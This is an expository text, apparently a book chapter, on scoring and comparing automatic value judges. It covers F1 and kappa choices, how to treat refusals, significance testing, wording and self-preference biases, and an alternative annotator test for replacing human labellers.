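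Scores from different versions of a benchmark are not directly comparable. If a new version changes 30 of 1,000 labels, the same judge's score can move by up to three points. Researchers should therefore state which version they used, and benchmark builders should rescore earlier judges' stored answers against the new version.

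## Scoring a judge and reading its errors

A researcher can score a judge by running it over the test set and comparing its labels with the reference labels. A judge can miss a value, report one that is absent, get a value's direction wrong or give no usable answer. No single score reflects all of these mistakes well.

### Accuracy, precision and recall

Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge's label matches the reference label. Precision and recall describe performance on one value. Precision is the share of the judge's reports of that value that are correct, and recall is the share of the texts expressing the value in which the judge finds it. F1 combines the two:

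F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a judge can't raise it much by reporting a value everywhere or only in the most obvious cases.

The more useful judge of a rare value can have lower accuracy. About 30 of the 14,569 test sentences in *ValuesML* express humility. Suppose one judge never reports humility, while another finds half of these sentences but also reports humility in 45 others. The second judge is less accurate because it makes about 60 errors and the first makes about 30, but only the second detects any humility.

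| | Never reports humility | Finds half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports | 0 | 15 |
| Mistaken reports | 0 | 45 |
| Missed sentences | 30 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Precision | none to calculate | 25% |
| Recall | 0% | 50% |
| F1 | 0 (by convention) | 0.33 |

Accuracy can also hide differences between judges when it is calculated across many values. In *EAVIT*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested several judges on the argument dataset. A fine-tuned BERT, a small encoder, had an accuracy of 0.79 and a prompted Llama-2 model had 0.76, but their F1 scores were much further apart, at 0.41 and 0.27.

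### Averaging over values

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the individual values, so rare values count as much as common ones. Micro-F1 adds up the correct reports, mistaken reports and misses for all values before calculating a single F1, so common values dominate. If every text has exactly one label and the judge must choose exactly one, each mistake is both a false report of one value and a miss of another. Micro-F1 then equals accuracy, so reporting both is redundant. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a classifier labels 80 of 100 items correctly but finds only half the items in one of three classes. Its micro-F1 is 80% and its macro-F1 is 75.7%.

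Researchers use the name "macro-F1" for two formulas. One averages the F1 scores, while the other averages precision and recall and then computes F1 from the two averages. Suppose that 100 texts express security and ten express power, and that a judge labels ten of the security texts correctly and calls everything else power. Security has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, and power has the reverse. Both F1 scores are 0.18, so their average is too. But precision and recall both average 0.55, so the second formula gives 0.55. Opitz and Burst (2019) prove in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that the gap can approach 0.5 and show that the two formulas can rank classifiers differently. They recommend the first, because the second rewards judges that overuse some labels and neglect others.

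Papers should therefore print the formula, but few do. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) checked the overview papers of 42 classification competitions and found a formula in fewer than a quarter. It also shows how the choice of measure can affect which system wins. One competition on the sentiment of tweets ranked 37 systems by average recall. The system in fifth place had the highest accuracy, and its recall varied less across the three classes (64% to 70%) than that of one of the two joint winners (51% to 88%).

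Unlike precision and F1, average recall doesn't depend on how common each value is, provided that the texts for each value stay equally difficult. Benchmarks should therefore publish recall for every value, even if they rank judges by macro-F1.

### Which measure fits which task

| What the judge returns | Main score | Also worth reporting | Trivial baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value per text | accuracy or macro-F1 | kappa; recall for each value | the most common value every time; a random value |
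| Any number of values | macro-F1 | precision and recall for each value | no values; every value; random values |
| Direction of a value | macro-F1 over support and opposition | share of items with both presence and direction right | "support" every time |
| A rating | weighted kappa | average size of the error; correlation | the most common rating every time |

Judge-human kappa is Cohen's kappa with the judge as one annotator and the human label as the other. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) recommends reporting it, rather than raw agreement, as the main figure. On MT-Bench, a set of human judgements of chatbot answers, the paper reports that judges with 80% to 85% raw agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. It attributes the low kappa to the dataset having three equally common labels, but with such labels kappa would be 0.70 to 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 implies that chance agreement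 was 62% to 71%, so some labels must have been much more common than others. Readers need a paper's label counts to check such explanations.

Direction needs a separate score. Kiesel and colleagues scored it only for values that the reference labels mark as present, whether or not the judge had found them. Their BERT baseline had an F1 of 0 for finding humility but 0.87 for its direction. That judge would be useless for finding out whether a model supports humility, because it would hardly ever detect humility at all. The direction score also ignores values that a judge reports by mistake, so the score suggested in the table is the share of items where the judge gets both the value's presence and its direction right.

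For ratings, such as a scale from "strongly opposes" to "strongly aligns", correlation alone is too lenient a test. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning, points out that a judge can correlate highly with human graders while being consistently stricter than they are. The average size of the error shows this difference in strictness. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges, of which 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with human ratings, but only 27 of those reached the top tier after a further test using kappa.

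Trivial baselines measure how much of a score a judge can get without reading the text. A judge that reports a value in every text has an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the value's frequency. At the frequencies in *ValuesML*, this gives 0.16 for societal security and 0.004 for humility. In the 2024 competition, the random baseline scored 0.06 for presence and 0.52 for direction, while the best judges scored 0.39 and 0.83. Since random answers also score much higher on direction, the gap between the best scores is little evidence that judges are better at it.

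In *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), the best of 25 judges matched the human rating of a summary's coherence 45% of the time on a five-point scale. Answering "4" every time would have matched it 35% of the time. A benchmark for value judges should also include a baseline that searches for words from a value dictionary, because a judge that barely beats it may be relying on the same words.

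### Twenty-one model runs on Russian texts

Chetvergov and colleagues gave the 1,000 texts of their Russian benchmark to 21 model runs. The prompt named Schwartz's ten values without defining them and asked for the three that fit best, in order. The main analysis leaves out one run that often gave no usable answer. In the other 20, the first choice matched the reference label 68.3% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing, and one of the three choices matched it 89.2% of the time, compared with 30%. Chance agreement is about 10%, so the pooled kappa is (0.683 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 0.65.

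The best run, Gemma-4-26B, scored 85.9%, followed by Qwen3.6-27B with 80.6%. Human annotators, who had definitions and examples to consult, scored 78.1%. The two models may share some tendencies with the models that proposed the labels, so their higher scores are not good evidence that they identify values better than people do.

The average also hides large differences between values. The judges found benevolence in 82% of the texts labelled with it, but found universalism in only 48% of those labelled universalism. When they answered "universalism", they were right 83% of the time, so their main problem with this value was choosing it too rarely, in 5.8% of their answers instead of 10%.

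When a model's first choice was wrong, its second or third choice was correct 68% of the time. This share was 87.5% if the wrong choice was next to the correct value on Schwartz's circle and 47.2% otherwise. Chetvergov and colleagues conclude that models often find the right region of the circle but have trouble ranking the values within it. A judge could produce a similar pattern without considering the alternatives, by always listing the two neighbours of its first choice. It would then recover the correct value after every neighbouring error and after no other. The models did more than this, since they recovered the correct value after 47.2% of the other errors, but listing neighbours may explain part of the 87.5%.

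### Which values judges confuse

Neighbouring values accounted for 50.9% of the 6,153 wrong first choices. Interpreting this figure requires knowing the share expected if the wrong answers were unrelated to the texts. That share depends on how often the model chooses each value. It would be 22% if errors were spread evenly over the nine possible wrong answers, two of which are neighbours of the correct value. A model that overuses security, for example, will produce many confusions between security and its neighbours just because it chooses security so often.

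Chetvergov and colleagues therefore built a baseline for each model by reshuffling its wrong answers among the texts it got wrong. This preserves the number of errors on each value and the number of times the model wrongly gives each label. Suppose a model makes 40 errors, none on security texts, and 20 of its wrong answers are "security". If ten of the 40 errors are on conformity texts, reshuffling will assign "security" to about five of those. If the model actually labelled nine of them "security", its overall preference for that label can't explain the excess.

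The researchers reshuffled the answers 10,000 times to get a baseline, in which an average of 24.4% of errors fell between neighbouring values on the circle. The actual share was twice as high. Values on opposite sides of the circle accounted for 6.4% of the actual errors, compared with 10.8% in the baseline.

The same method can test each direction of a confusion separately, giving 90 possible confusions among ten values. After a correction for the number of tests, 16 were more common than in the baseline, and eight of these recurred across models. The largest excesses were tradition read as conformity (4.5 times the baseline) and security read as power (4.3 times). All eight remained when the researchers kept only the 611 texts on which both human annotators had chosen the reference label, so doubtful reference labels are unlikely to explain them.

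Some of the confusions go almost entirely one way:

| Reference value | Judges' answer | Share of texts with that reference value | Reverse confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

Chetvergov and colleagues examined 62 texts on which at least ten of the 20 models had made the same common confusion. In 23 of these, the models mistook universalism for benevolence, typically by treating concern for everyone as care for particular people. For example, a model might interpret a demand for equal access to a service as charity.

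The shares in the table are not adjusted for how often each model uses each label, though. A model that seldom answers "universalism" will seldom mistake benevolence for it, so part of the asymmetry comes from how rarely the label is used overall. The prompt may have contributed to this, because the word "universalism" doesn't make clear that the value covers equality and nature. Running the models again with definitions in the prompt would show how much of the confusion comes from the name.

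Pooling the models can also make a confusion look more balanced than it is. When pooled, the models seem to confuse stimulation and hedonism about equally in both directions, but SOLAR-10.7B classified 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B classified 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. Errors were not noticeably more similar between models from the same family than between unrelated models. Researchers who want to correct for a judge's confusions therefore need to measure them for that judge.

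### Refusals and unusable answers

A prompted judge sometimes refuses to answer, or gives an answer that the scoring program can't extract an allowed label from. Chetvergov and colleagues left out one run, Phi-3-Medium, which gave a valid first choice for only 57.7% of the texts. The next lowest rate was 94.8%.

Refusals and malformed answers have different causes, so a benchmark should count them separately. Bellibatlu and colleagues asked judges which of two passages better answered a query about COVID-19. Of 1,000 requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, 583 produced a verdict, 249 a refusal and 168 a malformed answer. The model failed to follow the format in 22.4% of the 751 requests it did not refuse. Counting refusals as format failures would raise the rate to 41.7% of all requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the same requests.

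The counting method can change a judge's score by more than the difference between two judges. Suppose a value judge gave valid labels for 583 of 1,000 items, and 500 of those labels were correct.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out all invalid answers | 500 / 583 | 86% |
| Leave out refusals, count malformed answers as wrong | 500 / 751 | 67% |
| Count all invalid answers as wrong | 500 / 1,000 | 50% |
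| Assume that every missing label would have been right | 917 / 1,000 | 92% |

The last two rows are the lowest and highest scores the judge could have had if it had labelled every item. Leaving out invalid answers rewards a judge for avoiding difficult texts. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of medical exam questions, counts them as wrong for this reason, and so that every model is scored on the same number of items. But the score then partly measures formatting. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a standard extraction program failed on 98% of the smallest EuroLLM model's answers to one multiple-choice test, but on none of the nine-billion-parameter version's. Such failures are weak evidence of how well a model can do the task, and a better prompt or extraction program might fix them.

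When the question is whether a value is present, some researchers treat an unusable answer as "no". *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) compared this rule with leaving such answers out and found that the choice changed the ranking of some versions of the system under test. The rule gives judges far too much credit on rare values, since a judge that produced only unusable answers would be 99.8% accurate on humility. *Beyond Independent Labels* also assigns no values when an answer is unusable, but this happened in fewer than 0.2% of cases, so it hardly affected the results.

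The best main score counts every invalid answer as wrong, because a user of the judge gets no label for those texts. Researchers should also report the numbers of refusals and malformed answers, and the score on valid answers alone. Listing refusals by value and topic is useful too, because a judge that refuses to label texts about violence, for example, may leave out many of the texts that bear on security. To compare judges that refuse different items, researchers can add a score for the items that every judge answered, as Bellibatlu and colleagues do.

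### Partial credit for near misses

Reading conformity as security seems a smaller mistake than reading it as stimulation, which lies on the opposite side of Schwartz's circle. A score could reflect this with partial credit. *Smooth Operator* (2026), a study of how models judge directions in images, gives 1 point for the correct direction, 0.5 for one next to it and 0 for the rest. This rule would raise the average score on the Russian results from 68% to 76%. It would also double the score for random guessing from 10% to 20%, so the two averages are comparable only after correcting for chance.

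Partial credit can reward a judge for choosing a value to which it assigns a low probability. Suppose a judge gives power and conformity a probability of 45% each and security, which lies between them, 10%. If an adjacent value earns half credit, answering "power" earns 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.50 points on average, while answering "security" earns 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.55.

A more basic objection is that the circle describes which motives are compatible, and compatibility is a poor guide to how much harm a confusion does. A judge that reads universalism as benevolence would earn half a point each time, yet this is the most common one-way confusion in the table and could seriously mislead someone studying a model's concern for equality. The size of the credit is also arbitrary. *Beyond Independent Labels* places the 19 refined values at equal distances around the circle and describes this as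 only one reasonable choice.

Near misses are not always typical. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, only 19% of a fine-tuned judge's false reports were within two steps of a correct value, while 51% were at least eight steps from every correct value. For a sentence with one correct value, evenly spread errors would put 22% in each group. Sentences that express no value may inflate the 51%, since a false report there has no correct value to be close to. Even so, these results do not show the strong preference for neighbours found in the Russian study.

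Benchmark builders can keep exact matches as the main score and report the shares of neighbouring and opposite errors separately. If they want to give partial credit, the annotators' response sets are a better basis than the circle, because the sets differ from text to text.

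## Comparing different kinds of judge fairly

Prompted models, fine-tuned models and combinations of the two can all be tested on the same benchmark, but they rarely start with the same information. One judge may have been trained on thousands of labels from the benchmark's own annotators, while another was given only a definition. The difference between their scores then reflects this information as well as the quality of the methods. In 2024, Yao and colleagues compared 21 automatic judges of all the main kinds on ValEval. Those models are now outdated, so the ranking is weak evidence about current judges, but later comparisons have many of the same design problems.

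### How CLAVE works

CLAVE, the combined judge in this comparison, first learns from labelled examples. For each value, a program groups similar training texts. GPT-4 reads four of them at a time with their labels and writes general features, called concepts, that explain the labels. Each concept has to describe one characteristic and make sense without the example. One training text answers a user who wants to burn down a house for the insurance money, saying that this is illegal and suggesting filing a claim for fire damage. For this text, GPT-4 wrote the concept "Discouraging illegal activities and advising lawful actions." The program merges concepts that differ only in wording and keeps the remaining concepts as a list for that value.

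When a new text arrives, GPT-4 extracts its concepts without seeing a label, and the program searches the list for similar ones. If the similarity is above 0.7, where 1 means identical, the stored concept replaces the new one. Otherwise CLAVE keeps the new concept. A refusal to explain how to join a terrorist organization shares few words with the insurance answer, but it leads to the same stored concept.

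A small model, either Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B, then calculates the probability of each possible label and returns the most probable one. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned this model on the training labels and the concepts. The paper lists the text among the small model's inputs, but the printed prompt has slots only for the value's definition and the concepts. If the small model isn't given the text, it can't correct a concept that GPT-4 got wrong.

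CLAVE was clearly more accurate when a text matched a stored concept than when it needed a new one. Its accuracy therefore still depends on how well the training texts cover the situations in the test.

### The results on ValEval

The table gives accuracy in percent for five judges on two of the three value systems.

| Test set | GPT-4, basic prompt | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo | CLAVE with Llama | CLAVE with Mistral |
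|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks: original | 84.89 | 88.57 | 88.32 | 85.03 | 88.36 |
| Risks: perturbed | 81.20 | 76.50 | 78.48 | 78.79 | 83.99 |
| Risks: generalization | 89.60 | 53.51 | 74.05 | 85.41 | 88.65 |
| Schwartz: original | 53.79 | 76.29 | 77.97 | 69.85 | 75.26 |
| Schwartz: perturbed | 68.13 | 70.89 | 70.56 | 82.12 | 75.05 |
| Schwartz: generalization | 71.62 | 76.19 | 83.31 | 83.71 | 82.45 |

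Prompted GPT-4 did well on social risks, including those from an unfamiliar source, but scored only 53.79% on the original Schwartz items. Fine-tuned Mistral-7B did much better on the Schwartz items, but its score on social risks fell from 88.57% to 53.51% when the items came from a new source. CLAVE with Mistral avoided both weaknesses and scored 88.65% on the new risk items.

Yao and colleagues conclude that CLAVE offers the best balance. With Mistral, it has the highest average over the nine test sets, at 72.0%, compared with 69.3% for fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, a version of CLAVE ranks first among the automatic judges on only two of the nine sets, and about 60% of its lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo comes from the generalization set for risks.

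Two unrelated judges, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Kaleido-xl, both scored exactly 22.43% on that set, which looks odd because there were only two possible labels. Each judge probably gave every item the same label. If so, always giving the other label would have scored 77.57%, higher than any of the seven general models that Yao and colleagues fine-tuned. CLAVE with Mistral beats that baseline by 11 points, which is a real improvement but much smaller than its 35-point lead over Mistral alone.

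Newer prompted models may also have narrowed the gap on Schwartz's values. On the argument dataset, Zhu and colleagues got an F1 of 0.52 from GPT-4o with a single prompt and 0.58 when it reasoned about one value at a time. Fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small encoder, got 0.42. The texts and scores differ from ValEval's, so this doesn't show how GPT-4o would do there. Yao and colleagues still chose CLAVE for their Value Compass platform in 2025, arguing that strong commercial models are biased towards common values.

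### Unequal help

The fine-tuned judges and CLAVE learned from ValEval's full training sets, which come from the same sources as the original test items, whereas the basic GPT-4 prompt contained no labelled items. On the original moral items, adding six examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy from 39.01% to 53.07%, so its errors there evidently came partly from a lack of information about how the annotators used the labels. On the original Schwartz items, six examples raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

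Yao and colleagues also compared CLAVE with a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, giving both the same number of labels, from 10 to 100 per category. CLAVE's lead was largest with the fewest labels. This comparison is fairer, but only CLAVE used GPT-4. When the researchers replaced GPT-4 with the weaker ChatGPT, CLAVE's gain over the small models was smaller, so its score depends partly on the quality of the large model.

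Testing whether CLAVE needs the small model would require giving GPT-4 the full list of concepts and letting it choose the label itself. The closest judge to this in the comparison is AutoCalibrate, which has GPT-4 rewrite the value's definition using a few labelled examples. AutoCalibrate got 55.53% on the original Schwartz items, but it put at most eight examples in a prompt, while CLAVE's concepts came from the whole training set.

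Judges built for another label scheme have a different handicap, because their labels must be converted. Kaleido-xl got 35.42% on ValEval's original Schwartz items, about what random guessing would give. But in a test by Ye and colleagues that used 200 short statements, Kaleido correctly decided whether a statement supported or opposed a value 82.5% of the time. Its low ValEval score may come from the longer texts or the label conversion, as well as from poor judgement.

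Developers can also put unequal effort into the judges they compare. Yao and colleagues trained CLAVE's small model for eight passes through the data and the other small models for six. They chose the similarity threshold of 0.7 after trying several values, but ValEval has no validation set. If they used test items to choose it, CLAVE's scores are slightly too high. More work on the prompts might have helped GPT-4, but Bavaresco and colleagues found no consistent improvement from step-by-step reasoning, examples or paraphrased instructions on their 20 datasets.

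Costs are hard to compare because papers count different things. Yao and colleagues estimate that training and running a judge on one value system costs $50 for CLAVE with Mistral, $90 for fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and $106 for a fine-tuned Llama with 70 billion parameters. They list fine-tuned Mistral-7B at $0 because they leave out the cost of their own graphics processor. They give no figure for prompted GPT-4, the obvious alternative to CLAVE. ChatEval's discussions need several model calls per item, while the basic prompt needs one.

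Zhu and colleagues' judge, *EAVIT*, combines models in the opposite order from CLAVE. A fine-tuned Llama model labels each text five times. *EAVIT* accepts the values that nearly always appear, rejects those that rarely do, and asks GPT-4o about the rest, on average 3.3 of 20 values. Compared with a single prompt that defines all 20, this cut the input to GPT-4o from about 2,400 tokens (word pieces) to 450 and raised F1 from 0.52 to 0.69. But the 450 tokens don't include the five runs of the Llama model. That model had learned from the training set and about 8,000 generated examples, while GPT-4o used alone had seen no labelled examples.

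The groups of Yao, Zhu and Ye each tested their own judge against others and concluded that theirs was the best. Developers can favor their own method without being dishonest, because they understand it better than its rivals, spend more time improving it and tend to choose tests that suit it. Ye and colleagues, for example, tested their judge, ValueLlama, on statements from ValueBench, which also supplied some of the judge's training data, though they kept the tested values out of training. ValueLlama got the direction right for 183 of the 200 statements and GPT-4 Turbo for 175, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

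### How large a difference has to be

A score on a sample of items is an estimate of how the judge would do on all similar items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that researchers report how precise such estimates are. For accuracy *p* on *n* independent items, the standard error is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For a score of 88% on 1,000 items, the standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 1,000) = 0.010, or about one percentage point, and the 95% interval extends about two points either way. Fine-tuned Mistral-7B scored 88.57% on the original risk items, and CLAVE with Mistral scored 88.36%. The difference of 0.21 points is a fifth of a standard error, which is no reason to prefer either judge. Their 35-point difference on the generalization set is far too large to be due to chance.

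When two judges label the same items, researchers can compare them more precisely by looking at the items that only one judge got right. Here is an example with 1,000 items:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 820 | 55 | 875 |
| A wrong | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Judge A leads by 2.5 points. If the judges had labelled separate samples, the 95% interval for the lead would run from −0.5 to 5.5 points, which includes no difference. But most items are equally easy or hard for both judges and therefore can't explain the lead. The paired standard error depends on the share *d* of items that exactly one judge got right, here 8.5%:

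SE = √((*d* − gap²) / *n*) = √((0.085 − 0.025²) / 1,000) = 0.009.

The paired interval runs from 0.7 to 4.3 points, so A is probably better.

Macro-F1 has no such simple formula, but the bootstrap works for any score, and researchers also use it for kappa. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) describes the paired version. In each round, a program scores both judges on the same random sample of items and records the difference between their scores. The confidence interval comes from these differences. Drawing a separate sample for each judge would lose the advantage of pairing.

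The same reasoning shows how large a test set needs to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

*n* = 7.85 × *d* / gap²

items, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². If exactly one judge is right on 10% of items, this gives:

| Real gap | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 314 |
| 3 points | 872 |
| 2 points | 1,963 |
| 1 point | 7,850 |
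| 0.21 points | about 178,000 |

Even large benchmarks are often too small to reliably distinguish models with similar scores. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions. For four of the nine pairs of adjacent models in the ranking, the test was too small to reliably detect a gap of the observed size.

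### Many comparisons, repeated runs and related items

ValEval tested nineteen automatic judges on social risk, which makes 171 possible pairs. If all the judges were equally good, about eight or nine pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level.

Holm's correction prevents most such false alarms. The researcher sorts the *p*-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/171, the next with 0.05/170 and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. Judge A's lead in the example has a *p*-value of about 0.007. That is convincing if it was the only comparison planned, but if it was the smallest of 171 *p*-values, it would have to be below 0.0003. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences a researcher reports. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies either method to every pair of models, so that users can't correct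 only for the comparisons they decide to publish.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can remove most apparent findings. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested ways of reducing judges' biases in 20 combinations of model and method, and only two improvements remained significant after a Holm correction.

Resampling items doesn't measure how much a score depends on chance in training or generation. If five training runs of the same judge score 86%, 87%, 88%, 89% and 90%, publishing only the best run overstates the typical result by two points. Researchers should train each fine-tuned judge and run each prompted judge several times, then report the average and the spread. Yao and colleagues repeated their experiment on the number of labels five times, but their main table gives no spread for any judge.

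Items can also be related, because a judge that misreads a text may get several of its values wrong. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives Miller's correction:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*),

where *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are the scores on two items from the same text, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum counts every such pair in both orders. If a judge tends to be right or wrong on a whole text, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. With 100 texts, ten values each and a correlation of 0.2 between items from the same text, it rises from 1.0 to 1.7 points.

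A bootstrap should therefore draw whole texts, as with the *STONIC* answers, and keep each altered version with its original. The effect of grouping varies between benchmarks. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of research ideas, drawing whole groups widened the intervals by 11% to 27% and left the ranking unchanged. When Kotawala grouped the MMLU-Pro questions by subject, the number of neighbouring pairs that the test couldn't separate rose from four to six.

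### Wording, order and length

A prompted judge's score also depends on how the researcher words the instructions. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges each item four times, twice with each of two wordings that asked for the same decision. In one pair, one wording asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other asked whether it was "accurate". To exclude ordinary randomness, the researchers subtracted each judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts from its agreement across the two wordings.

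| Task | Agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|
| Choosing the more relevant passage | 3.4 points |
| Choosing the better answer | 4.5 points |
| Deciding whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |

The losses on the last two tasks clearly exceeded two points, even after a correction for similarities between models from the same company. Newer judges can be much steadier. On coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2 points, while Llama 3 8B lost 33.2. But a judge with a small loss can still be unstable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost only 5.4 points on coherence because it agreed with itself just 67% of the time to begin with.

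None of the tasks involved values, but the result for coherence is a reason to expect that the prompt's wording will affect a value judge's answers more when it uses a scale from "strongly opposes" to "strongly aligns" than when it answers yes or no. A comparison that uses a single prompt may therefore favour whichever judge that wording happens to suit.

Order matters most when a judge chooses between two answers. *Reliability without Validity* found that judges' preference for one position ranged from almost none in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19 percentage points from an even split in Qwen 3 8B. Qwen was also extremely consistent when it repeated the test, so a judge can give stable labels and still be biased. A value judge usually reads one text at a time, but the list of values in its prompt also has an order. Zhu and colleagues noticed that GPT models tended to choose values near the beginning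 and end of the list. Shuffling the list between runs would show how much this affects a score.

The evidence on whether judges are biased by length is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no relation between answers' length and the verdicts of any of its 21 judges. In *Judging the Judges*, however, three models favoured answers with added filler, while a Claude model preferred the shorter versions. The filler test isolates length better, because the first result comes from ordinary pairs of answers, where length and quality can vary together. To test a value judge for this bias, researchers can add a neutral paragraph to a text and check whether the labels stay the same.

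### Texts from the judge's own family

A judge may also treat its own writing differently. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges that answer yes or no to separate criteria, much as a value judge does. They began with criteria that a program could check, such as avoiding commas, and counted how often a judge passed an answer that had actually failed. Their measure is

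ratio = wrong passes for the judge's own answers / wrong passes for unrelated models' answers,

with both parts expressed as rates. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On instruction-following, GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.47, but the 95% interval ran from 0.48 to 2.53, so this could be chance. On coding tests its ratio was about 20, with an interval from 17 to 25. For medical advice there was no program to check the answers, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges as the reference. Self-preference shifted models' scores there by up to ten points.

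A panel of judges from different model families reduced the bias on instruction-following but didn't remove it. The direction of the bias also varies. Llama 4 Maverick graded its own medical advice more harshly than other models', and *UDA* (2025) reports self-preference from −38% to +90% across judges on one set of questions, so researchers can't correct every judge by the same amount.

These studies concern success or quality, and most value labels aren't grades. The bias could still matter for values that developers want their models to express. A judge might too readily label answers that sound like its own as benevolent. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) used GPT-4o as the only judge of ten models, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One of its two scores measures ethical endorsement, which a preference for models from the judge's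 own family could plausibly affect. Adding a judge from another company would be a simple way to check for this.

### A protocol for comparing judges

Some judges' developers use more value labels to adapt them than others do, so benchmark organisers can rank judges in separate tracks according to the number of labels used.

| Track | Value labels allowed | ValEval judges that would fit |
|---|---|---|
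| Definitions only | none | GPT-4 with the basic prompt, ChatEval |
| Few labels | up to ten per value | GPT-4 with six examples |
| Full training set | all the benchmark's training labels | fine-tuned Mistral-7B, CLAVE |
| Outside labels | labels from other datasets, with a full list | Kaleido-xl, FULCRA |

The budget should include every label that developers consult, even if they use it only to choose a prompt. A method such as CLAVE can enter several tracks with different numbers of labels, which would show how much it gains from each increase. Within each track, the comparison could proceed as follows:

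1. Before testing, the organisers name the main score and the few comparisons they care about most. They use a pilot sample to estimate how many items they need.
2. Every judge gets the same definitions, context and label options. For a judge with another label scheme, the developers fix the conversion on the validation set, and the organisers also report a simpler score, such as presence alone, that all the judges can produce.
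3. Developers may try the same number of prompts or training settings for each judge, for example ten, and choose between them on the validation set only.
4. Someone who did not develop any of the judges runs the test once, on items whose labels are still secret. Developers of rival methods can submit their own settings.
5. Combined judges compete against each of their component models alone, using the same model versions. For CLAVE, this includes the large model with the list of concepts and no small model.
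6. Each prompted judge runs with at least three wordings and a shuffled list of values. Each fine-tuned judge goes through at least three training runs. The main result is the average, with the spread beside it.
7. The organisers calculate paired intervals by drawing whole texts and apply Holm's correction to the planned comparisons. They list judges as tied if the test can't separate them.
8. They report errors separately for texts from each judge's own model family, and check whether neutral filler changes the labels.
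9. Beside each score, they print the model version, the number of labels used, the calls and tokens per text, and the total cost, including local computing.

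## Testing whether a judge can replace a human annotator

The best judge in a comparison may still label texts worse than a person would, so researchers need to compare it with human annotators before using it to replace them.

### The unknown ceiling

The simplest way to test a judge is to score it against the majority labels and accept it above some threshold. The right threshold is below a perfect score and differs between tasks, because individual people don't always match the majority either. In the Russian benchmark, people chose the reference label 78.1% of the time. A judge that scores 75% would be close to human performance there, but far below it on a task where people score 95%.

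*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) shows that the rate at which a judge matches the majority label can be misleading. On a dataset where crowdworkers chose among 16 possible relations between two words, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the majority only 39% of the time, yet it passed the paper's test for replacing a crowdworker. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time and failed. Pairs of people agreed with each other on 33% of the word relations and 66% of the MT-Bench items, so even a good judge could be expected to match the majority much less often on the word relations.

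Scoring both the annotators and the judge against the majority would favour the annotators, because each annotator's own vote helps decide the majority. Suppose three annotators and a judge all guess "yes" or "no" at random. Each annotator would match the majority 75% of the time, failing only when both of the others disagree with them. The judge would match it 50% of the time, although its guesses are no worse.

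### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues propose a test that avoids this problem by leaving out one person at a time. At least three people label the same items. For each item, the researcher calculates what share of the remaining people chose the judge's label and what share chose the left-out person's label. Whichever of the two has the higher share gets a point, and both get a point if the shares are equal.

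Suppose that annotators A and B label an item "adhere to", C labels it "oppose to", and the judge says "adhere to".

| Left out | Remaining labels | Judge's share | Person's share | Judge's point | Person's point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | adhere, oppose | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | adhere, oppose | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | adhere, adhere | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The judge ties with A and B and beats C. If its label had been "oppose to", it would have tied with all three. If its label had been "unrelated to", which nobody chose, it would have lost to A and B and tied with C.

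The average of the judge's points over all items is its advantage probability against that person, *ρ*(judge), and the person's average is *ρ*(person). The two can add up to more than 1 because ties count for both. The judge beats the person if the data show with enough certainty that

*ρ*(judge) > *ρ*(person) − *ε*.

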